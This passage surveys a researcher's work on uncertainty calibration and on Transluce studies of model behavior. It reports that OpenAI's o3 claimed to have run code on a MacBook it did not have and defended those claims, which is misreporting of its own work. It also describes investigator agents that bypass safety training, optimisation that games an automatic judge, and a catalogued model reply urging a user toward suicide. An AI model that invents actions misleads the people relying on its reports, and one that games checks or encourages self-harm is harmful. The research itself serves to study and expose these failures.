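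The image results are strong evidence that the method works when pairs are available. The other two tasks are artificial and use models of 19 million and 85 million weights, so they provide little evidence about whether a large language model would be calibrated enough on pairs of long answers.

### The need for a second answer

The main practical limit is that most datasets have only one answer per question, and using the same answer twice doesn't help. *Do You Understand Epistemic Uncertainty?* (Foglia, Bobbia and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model trained on repeated answers can estimate only its total uncertainty. In the coin example, it would learn that the second flip always matches the first and estimate a variance of 0.25 for both fair and biased coins.

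How serious this is depends on the field. In *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024) noted that several experts can label the same X-ray, and that a large model can supply many answers for training a smaller one. But a patient's health outcome happens only once. They argued that this limit is inherent in the problem, since single answers can't distinguish an ambiguous case from one the model fails to recognise.

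Ahdritz and colleagues also extended Johnson's theory from two answers to any number. Two answers give the average and variance of the true probabilities, but not their full distribution. Suppose 32% of coins always land heads, 32% always land tails and the rest are fair. The average is 0.5 and the variance is 0.16, the same as for the 0.9 and 0.1 coins. Pairs of flips can't distinguish the two collections, but longer runs can. For some common measures of uncertainty, two answers are enough.

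Foglia and colleagues adapted the method to predict quantities instead of categories and tested it on wind tunnel and acoustic measurements. The method suits experimental science well because researchers there often repeat measurements anyway. More recently, *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (2026) studied how to estimate second-order calibration error from data and correct for it. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) proposed a different standard, "epistemic calibration", which checks the average prediction separately for each uncertainty estimate a model gives. This standard is weaker than Johnson's in that it doesn't require the uncertainty estimate itself to be right.

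Other researchers have trained language models to state their confidence directly. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), a model reasons about a question, then gives a probability that its answer is correct. After training, it gave wrong answers with a stated confidence above 0.7 less than a tenth as often. This method needs no pairs, but training and testing the model requires questions whose answers can be marked right or wrong. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) asked three leading models to predict their own success before, during and after 100 programming tasks, and found that overconfidence was still a problem for AI agents in early 2026.

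### Earlier papers with Maddison

Johnson had already worked with Maddison on two more theoretical papers. *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms* (Lorberbom et al., 2021), on which Johnson was an equal first author, dealt with questions such as how a patient would have fared under a different treatment. The answer depends on assumptions about how chance enters the process, which data alone can't settle, so Johnson and his coauthors proposed learning the assumptions that best meet a chosen criterion, such as giving the least variable estimates of a treatment's effect.

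Johnson, Ayoub El Hanchi and Maddison then wrote *Contrastive Learning Can Find An Optimal Basis For Approximately View-Invariant Functions* (2022). Contrastive learning trains a network to recognise when two altered versions, such as two crops of a photograph, come from the same original. The three proved that this training can produce the set of features that gives simple predictors the best worst-case performance, provided that two versions of the same original usually call for similar answers.

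## Transluce and the move to Thinking Machines Lab

Transluce is a nonprofit that tests AI systems independently of the companies that make them and builds tools for doing so. Jacob Steinhardt and Sarah Schwettmann founded it and launched it publicly in October 2024. According to Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, 32% of its 2025 revenue came from personal donations by Anthropic employees, 6% from personal donations by OpenAI employees, and none from AI companies.

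When he announced his move to Transluce in December 2024, Johnson wrote that he wanted to build "open tech for understanding and anticipating new AI behaviors" and to work out what people should ask before deciding a system is safe to deploy. His last big project at Google, Penzai, was a tool for looking inside a model, but much of his work at Transluce was about model behavior, meaning what a trained model tends to do across many conversations and tasks, including what its makers did not intend.

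### Working backwards from a behavior

Studying a model's behavior is hard mainly because there are far too many possible prompts to try. A model might do something alarming in response to one question in a million, and a person typing questions by hand will probably never find it. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained a second model to do the searching. An investigator agent is a model trained or directed to find inputs that bring out a specified behavior in another model, called the target.

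Johnson was the third of seven authors, after Xiang Lisa Li of Stanford and Neil Chowdhury of Transluce and MIT. Steinhardt and Schwettmann were the last two. Transluce published a first version of the paper on 23 October 2024, about six weeks before Johnson announced that he was joining. Li and colleagues presented the paper at the ICML conference in July 2025. It is unclear how much of either version was Johnson's work.

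They treated the search as a problem of inference. A language model normally goes from a prompt $x$ to a response $y$. The investigator goes the other way: it starts with a response and infers which prompts could plausibly have led to it. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each prompt is

$$p_m(x \mid y) \propto p_m(y \mid x)\; p_m(x)$$

The first factor is how likely the target model $m$ is to give response $y$ to prompt $x$. The second is how likely the prompt is as ordinary text.

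The second factor matters because the easiest way to get a model to produce something is to tell it to. Suppose the prompt "The quick brown fox jumps" gets the response "over the lazy dog" 80% of the time, and "Repeat after me: over the lazy dog" gets it 90% of the time, but the first prompt is 50 times as common in ordinary text. A search for the highest success rate would choose the second prompt, which reveals little about when the model would produce the words without being told to. Bayes' rule gives the prompts weights of 0.8 × 50 = 40 and 0.9, so the first gets about 98% of the probability.

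Li and colleagues trained the investigator in three stages:

1. They gave the target model ordinary prompts, recorded its responses, and trained the investigator to predict the prompt from the response. This data is cheap, because running a model forwards is easy.
2. They had the investigator propose several prompts for each desired response, and trained it to prefer the ones that made that response more likely.
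3. They repeated the second stage several times, each time penalising prompts that earlier rounds would have been likely to produce, and combined the results.

They needed the third stage because the second tends to collapse into a single trick, usually some form of "repeat after me". What they wanted to maximise overall was

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_m(y \mid x)\big] + \beta_1 H(p_\theta) + \beta_2\, \mathbb{E}\big[\log p_m(x)\big]$$

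where $p_\theta$ is the investigator's distribution over prompts and $H$ is its entropy, a measure of variety. If $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are both 1, the best possible investigator follows Bayes' rule exactly. In their first experiment they used 0.6 and 0.1, which favours variety over natural wording, so the match with Bayesian inference is loose in practice.

That experiment used 4,096 passages that the target model had written as continuations of web pages. The second stage improved the investigator's success but cut its variety from 0.90 to 0.40. Combining four rounds raised variety to 1.43, and the best prompts also worked better than those from either earlier stage.

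The investigator can also start from a description of a behavior instead of exact words. It writes a response that fits the description, then looks for a prompt that leads to that response. To study hallucinations, Li and colleagues took 3,600 wrong answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. They tried to get Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, to support each one. They succeeded 85% of the time when they took the best of 25 prompts for each wrong answer, and 93% of the time when they pooled 75 prompts from three rounds.

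For the misconception that red makes bulls angry, the investigator asked which sights and sounds matadors use to provoke the bull, without mentioning red. Llama replied that the colour of the cape helps trigger the animal's instinct to charge. For the claim that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires, the investigator wrote as someone who had just been bitten, and Llama replied that an enzyme in the saliva was altering the victim's DNA.

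The 85% figure is the success rate of a determined search, so it is a poor guide to how often ordinary users would get false answers. The first training stage alone reached 82%, so the more elaborate stages added only a few points. Llama also judged its own responses. The vampire reply is arguably fiction, since the prompt reads like the start of a horror story. In the errors Johnson's "uncertain simulators" essay describes, the model guesses because it never learned the answer, whereas here it could well have learned the right answer and still gone along with the wrong one.

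The same method worked for about 81% of 3,804 descriptions of abnormal behavior from a psychiatric manual, such as having intrusive thoughts and trying to suppress them through repetitive actions. The investigators were also very effective at bypassing the target model's safety training, and some of their prompts worked on other companies' models.

Li and colleagues identified the automatic judge as their method's main weakness. A model trained to satisfy the judge may find responses that it accepts but a person wouldn't, and they saw this happen. They also used only single prompts, and expected later investigator models to hold whole conversations and use tools. *AuditBench* (2026) tested such agents on models with hidden behaviors. Its investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, was given instructions rather than special training, and had tools for sampling a model's responses in unusual ways or reading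 its internal activity.

### The laptop that o3 did not have

Johnson's next project at Transluce examined a pre-release version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. On 16 April 2025, the day OpenAI released o3, Transluce published *Investigating Truthfulness in a Pre-Release o3 Model*, by Chowdhury, Johnson, Vincent Huang, Steinhardt and Schwettmann. A reasoning model writes out a chain of thought before it answers. o3 could also use tools such as web search and Python while it reasoned, according to OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini.

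The team started with conversations they typed themselves. Then they had an investigator agent, built on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, hold many more. They searched the transcripts with automatic classifiers and Docent, Transluce's tool for analyzing what AI agents do. In a talk, *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Schwettmann explained how Docent can turn a plain description of a behavior, such as flattering the user, into a detailed procedure for deciding whether a transcript contains it.

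They found that o3 often claimed to have done things it had not done, especially running code, and defended these claims at length when the user questioned them. In one conversation, it said it had run code on a 2021 MacBook Pro "outside of ChatGPT" and copied the numbers into its answer. *Tendency to make up actions?* (2025) pointed out that o3 has some tools but cannot do this.

Johnson posted a follow-up the same day about another conversation, in which o3 had mentioned using a MacBook and the user asked for more details. According to the summary of o3's reasoning that ChatGPT shows users, o3 had no real laptop because it was an AI, and it needed to be clear that it was "just simulating this setup". But the answer began "Sure!" and described a 14-inch MacBook Pro from 2023 on which o3 said it usually tested short pieces of Python. Johnson called the mismatch between o3's reasoning and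 its answer "pretty striking".

Chowdhury and colleagues suggested several explanations. Some apply to any language model, such as a tendency to go along with what the user seems to assume. Two were specific to reasoning models, which in their tests made false claims about running code more often than OpenAI's ordinary GPT models did:

- Training that rewards a correct final answer gives the model little reason to admit that it can't do something.
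- OpenAI removed the chain of thought from earlier turns before the model wrote its next reply. If a user asked how it had reached an answer, the model no longer had the reasoning that produced it, so it might invent a plausible story.

The team couldn't test either explanation directly, because they had no access to o3's training. The second also doesn't explain Johnson's example very well, because the relevant fact was in the reasoning for that same reply, so the model had not lost it. But this was one conversation, and a summary of the reasoning may not match the full reasoning.

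An OpenAI spokesperson responded in general terms, telling TechCrunch that the company was still researching how to reduce hallucinations in all its models. *Tendency to make up actions?* reported that in OpenAI's own tests on PersonQA, a set of questions about people, o3 hallucinated 33% of the time, compared with 16% for the earlier o1. The smaller o4-mini did so 48% of the time. These figures measure false facts about people, not invented actions, so they support Transluce's finding only indirectly.

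Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *o3 Is a Lying Liar* that the false claims made o3 less useful and were a bad sign for later models, but he thought it was good news that they were so implausible that nobody could miss the warning. He cited o3's claim to have made several phone calls within eight seconds to check how a coffee company made its oatmeal. He also took the model's candid reasoning as a sign that OpenAI had not simply punished it for writing down an intention to lie. He thought such punishment would teach it to hide the intention and lie anyway.

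### WeirdChat

The o3 report dealt with one tendency in one company's models, while *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw et al., 2026) covers many kinds of strange behavior. Johnson was one of its six authors, with Chowdhury, Cassidy Laidlaw, Kaiying Hou, Schwettmann and Steinhardt. On 21 July 2026 they released a public catalogue of more than 1,300 behavior patterns and 175,000 annotated transcripts. The transcripts come from six models whose weights anyone can download: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemma 4 31B, Inkling, Nemotron 3 Ultra and two versions of Qwen3.6.

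Some of the patterns are fairly harmless, such as making up a name for the user. In one transcript, a user asks DeepSeek-V4-Flash in English about the ethics of throwing one person out of an overcrowded lifeboat, and the model replies in Russian. In another, a user who is tired and dirty from scrubbing the kitchen floor asks what cleans grout best. Inkling recommends baking soda and hydrogen peroxide, then makes a sexual advance.

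Others are dangerous. A user tells Qwen3.6-35B-A3B that his medical bills are ruining his family and asks how he can help them. The model tells him that the only loving thing to do is to end his life. Later in the same answer, it gives him a crisis line and explains that feeling like a burden is a symptom of depression.

Every behavior in the catalogue is a response to a single user message. Chowdhury and colleagues searched for these messages in two ways. One method used access to a model's internals to gradually evolve prompts towards a chosen behavior, and the other generated a very large number of prompts and tested them all.

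They then needed a reliable way to decide whether a response showed the behavior. They used Gemma 4 31B as the judge and gave it a rubric of yes-or-no questions for each behavior. Automatic searches are good at finding gaps in such rubrics. An early rubric for self-harm, for example, counted advice to put ice on the skin as harmful. So a person labelled transcripts from the search by hand. Where the judge's labels differed, a language model revised the rubric, and they repeated the process until the two sets of labels matched consistently.

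This addresses the problem of gaming the judge more carefully than the 2025 paper did, because people checked the rubrics against the transcripts most likely to exploit them. It doesn't remove the problem entirely, because Gemma 4 31B was also one of the six models under study and so judged its own responses, and any errors that both it and the human checkers miss would remain.

Once they had the transcripts, the team grouped similar prompts into patterns and reran the prompts many times to estimate how often each behavior appeared. Some behaviors appeared in about 1% of responses and others in nearly all of them. A language model ranked the patterns by how surprising or dangerous they were.

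The rates apply only to prompts that the search had already found, so they don't measure how often people run into these behaviors in everyday use. A model with more entries in the catalogue is not necessarily worse. Chowdhury and colleagues presented the catalogue as a starting point. They wrote that they did not yet have good answers for why DeepSeek switches to Russian or why Qwen encourages suicide. To find out, they suggested testing which parts of a prompt trigger the behavior, tracing it to the training data, and studying the model's internals.

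### Personas and the present role

On 24 November 2026, Johnson announced that he was joining Thinking Machines Lab to work on model behavior, character and alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend). Schwettmann announced the same move that day. The company makes Inkling, a large model with downloadable weights, and Tinker, a platform for customers to adapt models to their needs, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026). Inkling is the model that made the advance in the grout conversation, and it was released six days before WeirdChat.

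The "character" part of the job is close to an earlier interest of his. While still at Transluce, Johnson wrote on his home page that he especially wanted to understand how "personas" emerge in language models. A persona is a consistent character that a model displays in its answers. He was interested in how personas depend on the model's weights and on the "narrative structure" of its input and output, and how they relate to broader "character archetypes".

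The vampire prompt shows why the narrative might matter. It never asks the model to pretend, but it is written like a scene from a story, and the model answers as a character in that story would. o3's description of a laptop may be similar. People who test code usually own a computer, so a model speaking like a helpful programmer might describe one. The idea also recalls the simulated writers in Johnson's 2023 essay. But he has not published a study of how personas form, so the idea is still a research interest rather than a finding.

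In his announcement, Johnson complained that current methods for shaping how models behave are "ad-hoc and not open to public scrutiny", and promised to share his findings. Transluce had made a similar case that July in the essay *Toward a Public Science of Model Behavior*. The essay noted that AI companies publish some information about how their models behave, but measure that behavior in different ways and rarely give enough detail for outsiders to hold them to account. It called for open transcripts, so that readers can notice behaviors the original evaluators missed, and for shared tools that let outsiders challenge an evaluation, correct it or reuse its parts.

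That essay was mainly about measuring behavior, which outsiders can do by talking to a model. Johnson's complaint was about shaping behavior, and most of that happens during training, inside the company. WeirdChat recorded the behavior of a downloaded copy of Inkling, but a developer can also examine the training data, change it and train the model again. If Johnson can do that at Thinking Machines Lab and publish the results, other researchers could check explanations of a model's behavior as well as observations of it.
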